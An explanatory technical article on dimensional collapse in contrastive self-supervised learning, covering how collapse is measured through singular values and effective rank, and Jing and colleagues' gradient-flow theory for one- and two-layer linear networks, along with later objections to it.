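# Dimensional collapse in contrastive representation learning, and why small singular values stop growing

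## What dimensional collapse is and how it is measured

Dimensional collapse is a fault in neural networks that learn from unlabelled data. A network with this fault still gives different outputs for different inputs, but the outputs vary appreciably in only some directions. For example, if the output is a list of 128 numbers, the network maps each input to a point in a 128-dimensional space. After collapse, the points lie close to a flat slice of that space with fewer dimensions.

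Dimensional collapse is most puzzling in contrastive learning, because the training loss pushes the outputs for different inputs apart. Jing et al. (2021) found it there in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*. In simplified linear networks, they traced one form of it to the way weights grow. Each direction in the weights grows at a rate set by its own size, so a direction that starts weak stays weak. To judge that explanation, we first need to know what the training does, what counts as collapse, and how researchers measure it.

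### Contrastive learning and its loss

The standard example is SimCLR, introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020). Training takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two altered copies, or views, of each. The alterations, called augmentations, are a random crop resized to full size, sometimes a flip, a colour distortion, and a blur. Combining cropping with colour distortion matters because two crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues conjectured that with cropping alone a network can match views by colour and learn little else.

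Each view passes through two networks. The encoder, by default an image network called ResNet-50, turns the view into a representation of 2,048 numbers. The projector, a small network with one hidden layer, turns the representation into an embedding of 128 numbers, and the loss acts on the embedding. Chen and colleagues discarded the projector after training. They compared the two outputs with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen outputs, and the representation beat the embedding by more than 10%. Either output might collapse, and a measurement on one may not hold for the other.

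Two views of the same image form a positive pair, and views of two different images form a negative pair. In a batch of $2N$ views, each view has one positive partner and $2(N-1)$ negatives, which comes to 16,382 in the largest batches Chen and colleagues used. For a positive pair with embeddings $z_i$ and $z_j$, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

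Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way, 0 for two at a right angle, and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. The numerator grows as the two views of one image come together. The denominator sums over all the other views in the batch, including the positive partner, so the fraction also rises when the negatives move away from $z_i$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near embeddings from far ones. At a low temperature, the few most similar negatives dominate the sum. In one comparison on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, linear probes reached 64.4% accuracy at $\tau = 0.1$, against 59.7% at 0.05 and 58.0% at 1.

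The fraction lies between 0 and 1, and one can read it as the probability that the network assigns to the correct partner among all the candidates. The loss is then an ordinary classification loss. This reading and the name InfoNCE come from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), where the task was to pick out the true continuation of a sequence from among random samples.

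Jing and colleagues used a slightly different version for their theory:

$$L = -\sum_i \log \frac{\exp(-|z_i - z_i'|^2/2)}{\sum_{j \neq i} \exp(-|z_i - z_j|^2/2) + \exp(-|z_i - z_i'|^2/2)}$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the embeddings of the two views of input $i$. For vectors of length 1, $-|z - z'|^2/2$ equals $z \cdot z' - 1$, and the constant cancels between numerator and denominator. What remains is the SimCLR loss with $\tau = 1$ and with negatives from only one of the two sets of views. For vectors of any length the two versions part ways. Once each view sits nearer to its partner than to the negatives, a network can lower the second loss merely by making all its embeddings longer, whereas cosine similarity ignores length. The theory therefore describes weights that are free to grow.

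### Complete and dimensional collapse

Complete collapse occurs when a network gives the same output for every input. This minimizes a loss that only attracts positive pairs, since every pair matches perfectly, but it does not minimize InfoNCE. If all embeddings coincide, every similarity is 1, so all terms in the denominator are equal and the fraction is $1/(2N-1)$ for a batch of $N$ images. At SimCLR's default batch size of 4,096, the loss is then $\ln 8191 \approx 9.01$, the same as random guessing.

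The term "dimensional collapse" comes from Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 without negative pairs, only reducing the squared distance between two views. In one set of runs they gave the projector just two outputs so that they could plot every embedding. Without any normalisation, the embeddings shrank to a single point, and a linear probe on the representations scored 28.56%. They then added batch normalisation, which rescales each output coordinate to a fixed variance. The embeddings now formed a line, because the two coordinates varied together, and accuracy rose to 69.52%. When they also removed the correlation between coordinates, the embeddings spread over the plane and accuracy reached 72.45%.

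With 128 output numbers the same sequence gave a wider gap:

| Version | Probe accuracy | Average standard deviation per coordinate | Average correlation between coordinates | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 35.44% | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Variance fixed | 70.85% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 7.01 |
| Variance fixed, correlation removed | 84.41% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 39.04 |

The middle row shows dimensional collapse. Checking only that each coordinate varies would miss it. The training loss does not reveal it either, since in these runs the more collapsed network always had the lower loss.

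Jing and colleagues report that the repulsion in InfoNCE does not prevent dimensional collapse, although they call it intuitive to expect that it would, as it does complete collapse. A small calculation shows how weak the protection is. Consider a batch of four inputs where the two views of each match exactly and $\tau = 0.5$. If all the embeddings coincide, the loss is $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$. It falls to 0.46 if the four inputs sit at the corners of a square, which takes two dimensions, and to 0.35 at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, which takes three. Most of the available reduction comes from avoiding complete collapse, and the third dimension adds a little more. The loss for the square is the same in a 128-dimensional output space as in a two-dimensional one, because the cosine similarities are the same.

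Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rethinking The Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning* that a popular measure of how evenly embeddings spread over a sphere does not change when any number of constant zeros are appended to every embedding. The measure is the logarithm of the average of $\exp(-t\,|z_i - z_j|^2)$ over all pairs, usually with $t = 2$. Appending zeros leaves every pairwise distance the same, so the measure cannot show how many unused dimensions the embedding space has.

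The square and the tetrahedron also show that the loss is lower in three dimensions than in two, so an explanation of collapse has to account for why training does not reach the lower loss. Part of the answer may come from the direction of the gradient. In Jing and colleagues' version of the loss, the gradient on each embedding is a weighted sum of differences between embeddings. If the embeddings lie exactly in a plane, all their differences are parallel to it, so the gradient can only move them within the plane. If they lie almost in a plane, the outward push is small, in proportion to how far they already stick out.

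### Singular values and the covariance spectrum

To say how far a cloud of points sticks out in each direction, researchers use the singular value decomposition. Every matrix $W$ factors as $W = U S V^T$, where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular input directions of length 1, the columns of $U$ are perpendicular output directions of length 1, and $S$ is diagonal with entries that are never negative. Those entries are the singular values. The matrix takes the first input direction to the first output direction and stretches it by the first singular value, and so on down the list. For example,

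$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 1.6 \\ 0.08 & -0.06 \end{pmatrix}$$

sends the input $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(2, 0)$ and the input $(0.8, -0.6)$ to $(0, 0.1)$. Its singular values are 2 and 0.1. No entry of the matrix is zero, and the two rows are perpendicular, yet almost everything that comes out of it lies along the first output axis.

For a set of $N$ outputs $z_i$ with average $\bar z$, the matrix to decompose is the covariance matrix

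$$C = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i - \bar z)(z_i - \bar z)^T$$

The diagonal of $C$ holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries hold the covariances between coordinates. Because $C$ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, its singular values equal its eigenvalues, and each is the variance of the outputs along one principal direction. The spectrum is the list of these values from largest to smallest.

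The singular values of the covariance matrix can show collapse that the variances of single coordinates don't. Two coordinates with variance 1 and correlation 0.99 have a covariance matrix with singular values 1.99 and 0.01, so nearly all the variation runs along the diagonal line where the coordinates are equal. With 128 such coordinates, every pair correlated at 0.99, the largest singular value is 126.73 and the other 127 are 0.01 each. This is roughly the situation in Hua and colleagues' middle row.

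Small singular values in the weight matrix $W$ produce output directions with little variance. If the inputs $x$ have variance 1 in every direction, the outputs $Wx$ have covariance $WW^T$, and their variances along its principal directions are the squares of the singular values of $W$. In the two-by-two example, the singular values differ by a factor of 20, so the variances, 4 and 0.01, differ by a factor of 400. We can therefore use a theory about the singular values of the weights to predict collapse in the outputs.

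Jing and colleagues (ICLR 2022) trained a SimCLR network on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the data), collected its 128-number embeddings for the validation images, and plotted the logarithms of the singular values of $C$ in order. Some of the singular values fell towards zero. Hua and colleagues had used the term "dimensional collapse" for methods without negative pairs, and Jing and colleagues extended it to contrastive learning.

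### How small is collapsed?

Measured variances are rarely exactly zero, so Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, call a $D$-dimensional output collapsed to $r$ dimensions when the remaining $D - r$ eigenvalues of its covariance are at or below some small $\epsilon$. Whether an output counts as collapsed then depends on $\epsilon$. Outputs with eigenvalues 1, 1, 0.0001 and 0.0001 have collapsed to two dimensions if $\epsilon$ is 0.001, but have not collapsed if it is 0.00001. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) uses the term "soft collapse" for outputs that technically use every direction but effectively use only a few.

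Counting the singular values above zero is unreliable because rounding error alone can change the count, as Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) point out in *RankMe*. Numerical software usually counts only those above a cutoff, which is the largest singular value times the longer side of the matrix times a constant of about $10^{-7}$ for single-precision numbers. For a table of 25,600 embeddings, the cutoff is roughly 0.0026 of the largest singular value. It guards against rounding error but doesn't show whether a direction is strong enough to be useful.

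Garrido and colleagues therefore adopted a smooth count that needs no cutoff. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, had proposed it for signal processing, as an extension of matrix rank from whole numbers to real ones. Let $Z$ be the table of embeddings, one row per input and $K$ columns, with singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$. Then

$$\mathrm{RankMe}(Z) = \exp\Big(-\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j} + \epsilon$$

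with a tiny $\epsilon$, here only for numerical safety. Dividing by the sum turns the singular values into shares, the sum in the exponent is the entropy of those shares, and the exponential converts entropy back into a number of directions. If $m$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the result is $m$. The lowest possible value is 1 and the highest is the smaller of $N$ and $K$.

For example, the spectrum (1, 1, 0.01, 0.01) sums to 2.02, so the shares are 0.495, 0.495, 0.005 and 0.005. The two strong directions contribute 0.696 to the entropy and the two weak ones 0.053, for a total of 0.749. Since $\exp(0.749) \approx 2.11$, the outputs use about 2.1 of their 4 directions by this measure, while the rounding-error cutoff would count all 4.

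The formula uses the singular values of the embedding table, not of the covariance matrix, and the difference is easy to miss. As *PEIRA* (2026) notes, each singular value of the table is the square root of $N$ times the matching eigenvalue, provided that nobody subtracts the average first. Other work feeds the eigenvalues themselves into the same entropy formula, among it *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026), and likewise calls the result effective rank. Squaring makes weak directions weaker still, so this second version comes out lower whenever the spectrum is uneven:

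| Singular values of the embedding table | RankMe | Effective rank from covariance eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1, 1, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.11 | 2.00 |
| 1, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | 2.02 | 1.12 |

The last two rows have nearly the same RankMe but quite different spectra. One has two strong directions and two that have nearly vanished, while the other has one strong direction and three weak ones. A single number cannot capture this difference, so the whole spectrum is better evidence for a theory about which directions grow.

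The measures also differ in whether they subtract the average embedding. The covariance matrix and the effective rank in *IConE* (2026) both subtract it, while RankMe uses the uncentred table of embeddings. If all embeddings share a large offset, the uncentred table has one very strong direction, which lowers RankMe even when the embeddings spread evenly around that offset. Effective ranks from two papers are comparable only if both computed them in the same way.

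*A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) also lists the slope of a power law fitted to the spectrum and the area under the spectrum's curve as measures. RankMe has become the usual choice, partly because it needs no labels and has nothing to tune. Garrido and colleagues advise comparing it only between runs of the same training method, since other things besides rank affect how useful a representation is.

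Tracking effective rank during training also shows how collapse develops. In *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026), runs without negative pairs or added regularisation stayed at low rank throughout training. Contrastive runs began at a higher rank but did not stabilise, whereas an explicit penalty kept the rank steady in most settings. Each curve is an average over five random seeds. These results fit the square and tetrahedron examples, in which repulsion spreads points along some directions but does not guarantee spread along the others.

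### Gradient flow

The theory also needs a way to follow weights through time. Gradient descent changes the weights in steps, $W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta \nabla L(W_t)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, and it replaces the step rule with a differential equation:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\nabla L(W)$$

The advantage of the continuous-time equation is that one can sometimes solve it by hand. For a single weight $w$ with loss $-w^2/2$, the gradient is $-w$, so $dw/dt = w$ and $w(t) = w(0)\,e^t$. After one unit of time the weight has grown by a factor of 2.72. Ordinary gradient descent gives nearly the same result when steps are small. Ten steps of size 0.1 give a factor of 2.59, and a hundred steps of size 0.01 give 2.70. The weight also grows at a rate proportional to its size, which is the property at the centre of Jing and colleagues' argument. A weight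 that starts at 0.1 gains 0.17 in the first unit of time, while one that starts at 0.01 gains 0.017.

Practical training differs from this idealisation. Jing and colleagues assume plain stochastic gradient descent, without momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) or weight decay (which shrinks the weights slightly at each step). SimCLR's default recipe used LARS, an optimiser that sets the step size separately for each layer, with a learning rate of 4.8 and a small weight decay.

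## Theory with one linear layer: collapse caused by strong augmentation

Jing and colleagues began with the simplest network that can collapse, which has a single weight matrix $W$. The embedding is $z = Wx$, with no normalisation, and the loss is their squared-distance version of InfoNCE. They model an augmentation, such as a crop or a colour change, as random noise added to the input $x$. The strength of the augmentation in each direction is the variance of this noise, which can be compared with the variance of the data.

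### The growth matrix

Write $D_i = |z_i - z_i'|^2/2$ for the two views of input $i$, and $D_{ij} = |z_i - z_j|^2/2$ for two different inputs. The loss for input $i$ then splits into two parts:

$$L_i = D_i + \log Z_i, \qquad Z_i = e^{-D_i} + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{-D_{ij}}$$

Differentiating the logarithm gives each distance a weight, its share of $Z_i$:

$$\alpha_{ii} = \frac{e^{-D_i}}{Z_i}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{-D_{ij}}}{Z_i}$$

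These softmax weights are positive and sum to 1 for each input. In the classification reading of the loss, $\alpha_{ii}$ is the probability of the correct partner and $\alpha_{ij}$ that of the wrong candidate $j$. If the distances change slightly, the loss changes by

$$\delta L_i = (1 - \alpha_{ii})\,\delta D_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij}\,\delta D_{ij}$$

In the linear model $D_{ij} = |W(x_i - x_j)|^2/2$, and its gradient with respect to $W$ is $W(x_i - x_j)(x_i - x_j)^T$. Substituting this, doing the same for $D_i$, and summing over inputs gives $\nabla L = -WX$ with

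$$X = \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij}(x_i - x_j)(x_i - x_j)^T - \sum_i (1 - \alpha_{ii})(x_i' - x_i)(x_i' - x_i)^T$$

Gradient flow moves the weights against the gradient, so

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = WX$$

Jing and colleagues reach the same equation through the gradient on each embedding. (Their main text prints one term of $X$ with the wrong sign, and their appendix has it right.)

The first sum in $X$ is a weighted covariance of the data and the second is a weighted covariance of the augmentations. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ of an input's negatives add up to $1 - \alpha_{ii}$, so each input has the same total weight in both sums. For a unit vector $v$, $v^T X v$ is positive if different inputs differ more along $v$ than two views of one input do, and negative if they differ less. *Understanding Deep Contrastive Learning via Coordinate-wise Optimization* (Tian, 2022) derives the same matrix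 for a broad family of contrastive losses, which differ only in their weights.

The softmax weights are larger for negatives whose embeddings are already close. Take three inputs, A at (0, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (3, 0), and let $W$ have singular value 1 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second. The embeddings of A and B are then close together, and C's is far from both. If the two views of A match exactly, the weights for A are 0.498 on its other view, 0.496 on B and 0.006 on C. The difference between A and C is three times as long as the one between A and B, so it would count nine times as much in an unweighted covariance. After weighting, A's comparison with B adds 0.50 to $X$ along the second axis, and its comparison with C adds only 0.05 along the first. In this case, the weights therefore make A's contribution to $X$ larger along the axis where $W$ has the smaller singular value.

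### Solving the equation

Suppose first that $X$ stays constant. The equation then has the solution

$$W(t) = W(0)\exp(Xt)$$

Because $X$ is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors. For an eigenvector $q$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the solution gives $W(t)q = e^{\lambda t}W(0)q$, so the network's response to inputs along $q$ grows exponentially if $\lambda$ is positive and decays to zero if $\lambda$ is negative. Jing and colleagues conclude that when augmentation is strong enough to give $X$ negative eigenvalues, some singular values of $W$ vanish, as do some singular values of the embedding covariance matrix.

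The same equation gives the speed of each singular value. Let $\sigma$ be a singular value of $W$ with input direction $v$ and output direction $u$, so that $u^T W = \sigma v^T$. Its rate of change is

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = u^T \frac{dW}{dt} v = u^T W X v = \sigma\,(v^T X v)$$

The rate is the singular value itself times the strength of $X$ along its input direction.

A network with two inputs illustrates the possible outcomes. Suppose the weighted data variance is 1 along both axes, the noise acts only on the second axis, and $W$ starts diagonal, so each axis keeps its own singular value.

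| Noise variance on axis 2 | Growth rates (eigenvalues of $X$) | Singular values at $t = 0$ | At $t = 2$ | At $t = 4$ | Ratio at $t = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 and −0.5 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.74 and 0.037 | 5.5 and 0.014 | 403 |
| 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.74 and 0.27 | 5.5 and 0.74 | 7.4 |
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.1 and 0.01 | 0.74 and 0.074 | 5.5 and 0.55 | 10 |

In the first row, the noise is stronger than the data, and the second singular value decays. In the second row, both singular values grow, but at different exponential rates, so their ratio keeps rising. A direction can therefore become negligible compared with the others even when the data vary more along it than the noise does.

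In the third row, the second singular value starts ten times smaller than the first and grows ten times more slowly at every moment. The gap between the two singular values widens from 0.09 to 4.9, but their ratio stays at 10. The same holds for any weight matrix when $X = \lambda I$, since then $W(t) = e^{\lambda t}W(0)$ and every singular value grows by the same factor. RankMe depends only on each singular value's share of the total, so it does not change either. Proportional growth alone therefore preserves any unevenness in the initial weights but does not cause collapse.

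The ratios change only if $X$ differs between directions, as it does under uneven augmentation, or if the large singular values grow faster than in proportion to their size. A second layer makes them grow this way, because each layer's growth is multiplied by the size of the other layer.

Tian found the same exception with a different analysis. When the softmax weights are fixed and the overall size of the network's weights is held constant, training a linear network concentrates all of $W$ on the strongest direction of $X$. But if $X$ has two equally strong directions, the solution for a single layer can use both.

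The assumption of a constant $X$ cannot hold for long, because the softmax weights depend on the embeddings. With $X$ constant, the solution grows without limit in the positive directions of $X$. In actual training, once each input is far from its negatives, $\alpha_{ii}$ approaches 1, both halves of $X$ shrink, and growth slows. The weights also shift towards close pairs, as in the example of A, B and C. Tian notes that changing softmax weights can magnify the weakest directions of $X$, so the network may not end up with a single direction, and leaves the joint behaviour of the weights and the network for future work. The exponential solution is therefore most reliable over a short stretch of training.

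### The simulation and a disputed assumption

Jing and colleagues tested the prediction with a 16-by-16 weight matrix $W$. Their inputs were Gaussian with the same variance in all 16 directions, and the augmentation added Gaussian noise of variance $k$ to eight of those directions. With equal softmax weights, $X$ is then proportional to 1 in the clean directions and to $1 - k$ in the noisy ones. When they trained at several values of $k$, strong noise made some singular values of $W$ vanish.

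Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues point out in *Content suppresses style* (NeurIPS workshop, 2022) that the same plot shows collapse for some $k$ below 1. Noise stronger than the data is therefore sufficient for collapse in this model but not necessary. This may be because a direction that grows more slowly can fall far behind even if its growth rate is positive, as in the second row of the table.

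A more serious objection concerns which views carry the noise. Ziyin, Lubana and colleagues (2022) argue in *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?* that plain InfoNCE does not collapse in this setting, however strong the augmentation is. Suppose the data have variance $a$ along some direction and every view, including every negative, carries its own noise of variance $c$. The squared difference along that direction then averages $2a + 2c$ between views of two different inputs and $2c$ between two views of one input. Early in training, when the layer's weights are small and the softmax weights are nearly equal, $X$ subtracts the second average from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves $2a$.

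If only the second view $x_i'$ carries noise, the two averages are $2a$ and $c$, and $X$ turns negative once $c$ exceeds $2a$. The simulation of Jing and colleagues appears to use this setup, because they hold the covariance of the differences between inputs fixed while $k$ varies. Their formula for $X$ is correct in both cases, but whether strong augmentation can make $X$ negative depends on the case. The cancellation argument applies more directly to SimCLR, which augments every view.

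The noise still weakens a direction after it cancels from the early growth rate. Ziyin and colleagues expanded the loss around $W = 0$ to fourth order for Gaussian data and noise. At the minimum, when the noise and the data share their principal directions, the squared singular value along each direction is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{a}{2(a + c)^2}$$

For $a = 1$ this is 0.5 without noise and 0.005 at $c = 9$. In the embeddings of unaugmented inputs, the noisy direction therefore has a hundredth of the variance of a clean one, but its variance never reaches zero. In a simulation with 32 input directions, the smallest singular values shrank as the formula predicts and did not vanish. Whether that counts as collapse depends on the cutoff, as with the definitions based on a small $\epsilon$.

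Normalising the embeddings brings full collapse back. Ziyin and colleagues modelled normalisation as a penalty that holds the average squared length of the embeddings at 1. A direction then collapses if its ratio $a/(a + c)$ is more than $2/d$ below the average ratio, where $d$ is the number of directions in use. With 128 directions, that margin is about 0.016. If 127 of them carry no noise, the formula predicts that the last one collapses when its noise variance is only 2% of its data variance. Because the average squared length is fixed, giving more variance to one direction leaves less for the others, and the loss falls most when the variance goes to the directions with the least noise.

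Their simulation roughly matched the theory, but with embeddings scaled to length 1, the smallest singular values fell to zero at a noise variance far below the smallest data variance, which was about 0.2. They also trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and recomputed the loss after rescaling the top and bottom halves of the last layer's singular values. As augmentation grew stronger, the loss surface changed shape in the same way as in the linear model.

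Jing and colleagues limit their result to linear networks. They expect strong augmentation to matter in nonlinear networks too, but whether an augmentation counts as strong would then depend on its higher-order statistics, its relation to the shape of the data distribution, and the network's capacity, as well as on variances. A network with enough capacity might undo an augmentation that a single linear layer can only suppress.

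### Collapse as the optimum of the loss

In a workshop paper, Rusak and colleagues study which encoder minimises the loss, regardless of the path training takes. They assume that hidden factors generate each input. The two views of an input share some of these factors exactly, which they call content, and differ in the others, which they call style. In a photograph, the kind of object might be content and the colour balance style.

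An encoder that discards style maps both views of an input to the same point. It can then stretch the content directions without limit, which moves negatives apart while positive pairs stay together, so the loss approaches its minimum of zero. The paper proves this for linear encoders and extends it to nonlinear ones. The result requires at least one content factor. If every factor varies between views, discarding them all maps every input to the same point, which is complete collapse and has a high loss.

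The proof shows that a collapsed encoder is optimal, but not that it is the only optimum. An encoder could keep style at a fixed scale and stretch content without limit. For a finite set of inputs with different content, the distances to negatives would then grow while the distance within each positive pair stayed the same, so the loss would also approach zero. Without normalisation, the argument is therefore better evidence that style becomes negligible relative to content than that the encoder loses rank exactly.

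The experiments compared trained encoders with one that recovers every factor exactly:

| Setting | Encoder | Loss | Part from matching views | Part from spreading inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors in a box, no normalisation | Exact recovery | 7.71 | 0.02 | 7.69 |
| Factors in a box, no normalisation | Trained | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Factors on a sphere, normalised | Exact recovery | 9.07 | −0.19 | 9.26 |
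| Factors on a sphere, normalised | Trained | 8.32 | −0.97 | 9.29 |

The trained encoder reached a lower loss in both settings. In the box, the improvement came entirely from spreading the inputs, which stretching alone can achieve, and the view-matching term got slightly worse. On the sphere, where stretching is impossible, the improvement came from matching the views, so the sphere is the cleaner test of the argument.

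In a linear version with eight factors, style collapsed whenever the data contained at least one content factor, but not otherwise. Using a lower temperature for the content dimensions than for the style dimensions restored the spectrum.

When strong augmentation gives $X$ a negative eigenvalue, the weights along that direction decay because shrinking them lowers the loss. Better optimisation then only reaches the collapsed solution sooner, so preventing collapse requires changing the loss or the augmentations. Under slow growth, by contrast, using the weak direction would lower the loss, but training has not yet got there. More steps, larger initial weights or a different optimiser could help in that case.

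The two can also act together. In the workshop paper's analysis of the linear dynamics, content directions have larger gradients than style directions because content varies less between views. Training therefore moves towards the collapsed optimum from the start, and the difference in variation determines how fast.

### Augmentation strength in trained networks

In *Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, Cosentino, Sengupta and colleagues (2022) measured the link between augmentation and rank in trained networks. They trained SimCLR on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 encoder and a linear projector from 512 to 128 dimensions, using three levels of augmentation. The strongest allowed crops as small as 8% of the image and heavy colour changes, and the weakest kept at least 90% of the image and barely altered the colours. The stronger the augmentation, the lower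 the rank of the projector's weights, but the encoder's output kept a rank of about 512 at all three levels.

Cosentino and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear projector, which is a one-layer network whose inputs are the encoder's outputs. They show that the part of the loss that matches views is lowest when the projector sends to zero every direction in which augmentation moves the encoder's output. The more such directions there are, the lower the projector's rank. However, the encoder also changes during training, which the one-layer model leaves out.

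Weakening the augmentations would avoid this collapse, but augmentation can also be too weak. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports experiments on synthetic data in which weak augmentation left inputs of the same class isolated from one another, while overly strong augmentation mixed the classes. Both extremes hurt later classification.

The alternative is to change the loss so that it tolerates variation between views. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, gave each embedding direction its own trainable weight in the distance, so that the loss does not favour removing factors that vary strongly between views. They prove that the minimum of this loss recovers all the factors, up to rotations among factors that vary equally, if the data meet the model's assumptions. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the new loss recovered more of the information that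 ordinary InfoNCE loses, but classification accuracy fell.

*Contrastive Learning with Consistent Representations* (2023) similarly found that adding a consistency requirement to contrastive training produced encoders with fewer small singular values than two baselines on ImageNet-100. The paper suggests that the requirement captures variation that ordinary contrastive training would suppress. Both results are consistent with the loss removing directions that augmentation disturbs, but neither experiment tests whether singular values also grow more slowly in directions that augmentation leaves alone.

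## Theory with two linear layers: why small singular values fall behind

Strong augmentation cannot fully explain collapse. If the data vary more than the augmentations in every direction, the growth matrix $X$ is positive definite ($v^T X v > 0$ for every direction $v$), so all directions of a single linear layer grow. Jing and colleagues point out that deep networks still collapse in practice, and they looked for the cause in how adjacent layers affect each other's growth.

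The model adds a second weight matrix, so the embedding becomes $z = W_2 W_1 x$, where both matrices are $d \times d$ and there is no bias, activation function or normalisation. The loss stays the same. Since the product of the two matrices is itself a $d \times d$ matrix, the network can compute the same functions as before, and only the path that training takes changes. If that path favours low-rank solutions, the preference comes from the training procedure rather than the loss, which is called implicit regularisation.

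The method comes from supervised learning, where a network learns to reproduce given outputs. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solved the training equations of linear networks with several layers. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) then showed how depth changes the growth of each singular value for a broad class of losses. Jing and colleagues applied the same tools to the contrastive loss.

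### Gradients and a conserved quantity

For a single layer $W$, the gradient of the loss is $-WX$. With two layers the same formula gives the gradient with respect to the product $W_2 W_1$, and the chain rule passes it on to each factor. Under gradient flow,

$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^T W_2 W_1 X, \qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt} = W_2 W_1 X W_1^T$$

Each layer's growth depends on the other. If $W_2$ shrinks a hidden direction almost to nothing, $W_1$ receives almost no gradient along it, and vice versa.

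The hidden layer has its own set of directions, and two matrices describe how strongly the weights use them. $W_1 W_1^T$ measures how strongly the first layer feeds each hidden direction, and $W_2^T W_2$ measures how strongly the second layer passes it on. Their rates of change are the same:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(W_1 W_1^T) = W_2^T W_2 W_1 X W_1^T + W_1 X W_1^T W_2^T W_2 = \frac{d}{dt}(W_2^T W_2)$$

The difference between them therefore never changes:

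$$W_1 W_1^T - W_2^T W_2 = C$$

This holds even when $X$ varies during training. It also holds for any other loss that depends on the weights only through their product.

In the scalar case, the network has one weight $a$ in the first layer and one weight $b$ in the second. Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the output, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Saxe and colleagues used this symmetry to derive that $a^2 - b^2$ stays constant during training. If the weights start at 0.3 and 0.1, the difference of squares stays at 0.08, so when $a$ has grown to 2, $b$ must be 1.98. The weights began in the ratio 3 to 1 but are now nearly equal.

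Tian proved the same conservation law for each pair of adjacent layers in a contrastive linear network of any depth. The layers are balanced if $C = 0$, meaning they have equal singular values along each shared hidden direction. Very small initial weights make $C$ very small, so theorists often treat this initialization as approximately balanced.

### Alignment of the two layers

To follow single directions, Jing and colleagues decompose both matrices, $W_1 = U_1 S_1 V_1^T$ and $W_2 = U_2 S_2 V_2^T$. The columns of $U_1$ are the hidden directions into which the first layer sends its outputs, and the columns of $V_2$ are the hidden directions that the second layer stretches by its singular values. The product is

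$$W_2 W_1 = U_2 S_2 (V_2^T U_1) S_1 V_1^T$$

The middle matrix, $A = V_2^T U_1$, describes how the first layer's output directions align with the second layer's input directions. If $A$ is the identity, the strongest output direction of the first layer coincides with the strongest input direction of the second, and so on, so the singular values of the product are the products of the layers' singular values. Otherwise, each output direction of the first layer spreads over several input directions of the second, and the singular values of the product don't follow such a simple rule.

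Jing and colleagues prove that $A$ tends to the identity under three conditions. The product $W_2 W_1$ must never be zero, $X(t)$ must be positive definite at all times, and the singular values of each layer must be distinct in the limit. Their proof starts from the sum of the squared entries of $W_1$, which grows at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|W_1\|_F^2 = 2\,\mathrm{tr}(W_2 W_1 X W_1^T W_2^T) > 0$$

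From this they conclude that both layers grow without bound. Because $C$ does not grow, it becomes negligible, and in the limit they set $W_1 W_1^T = W_2^T W_2$, which means $U_1 S_1^2 U_1^T = V_2 S_2^2 V_2^T$. The eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with distinct eigenvalues are unique apart from their signs, so $U_1 = V_2$.

### The growth law

Once the layers align, each direction has its own pair of equations. The rate of a singular value is $u^T (dW/dt)\, v$, as for one layer. For the first layer, substituting the gradient gives $u_1^T W_2^T W_2 W_1 X v_1$. Since $u_1$ is also an input direction of the second layer, multiplying it by $W_2^T W_2$ only scales it by $\sigma_2^2$. Writing $x = v_1^T X v_1$ for the strength of the growth matrix along the input direction,

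$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt} = \sigma_1 \sigma_2^2\, x, \qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt} = \sigma_2 \sigma_1^2\, x$$

Jing and colleagues summarise these equations by saying that the singular values "have gradients proportional to themselves". That description also fits a single layer, where proportional growth leaves the ratios between singular values unchanged. With two layers, small singular values fall behind because each gradient has an extra factor, the square of the other layer's singular value.

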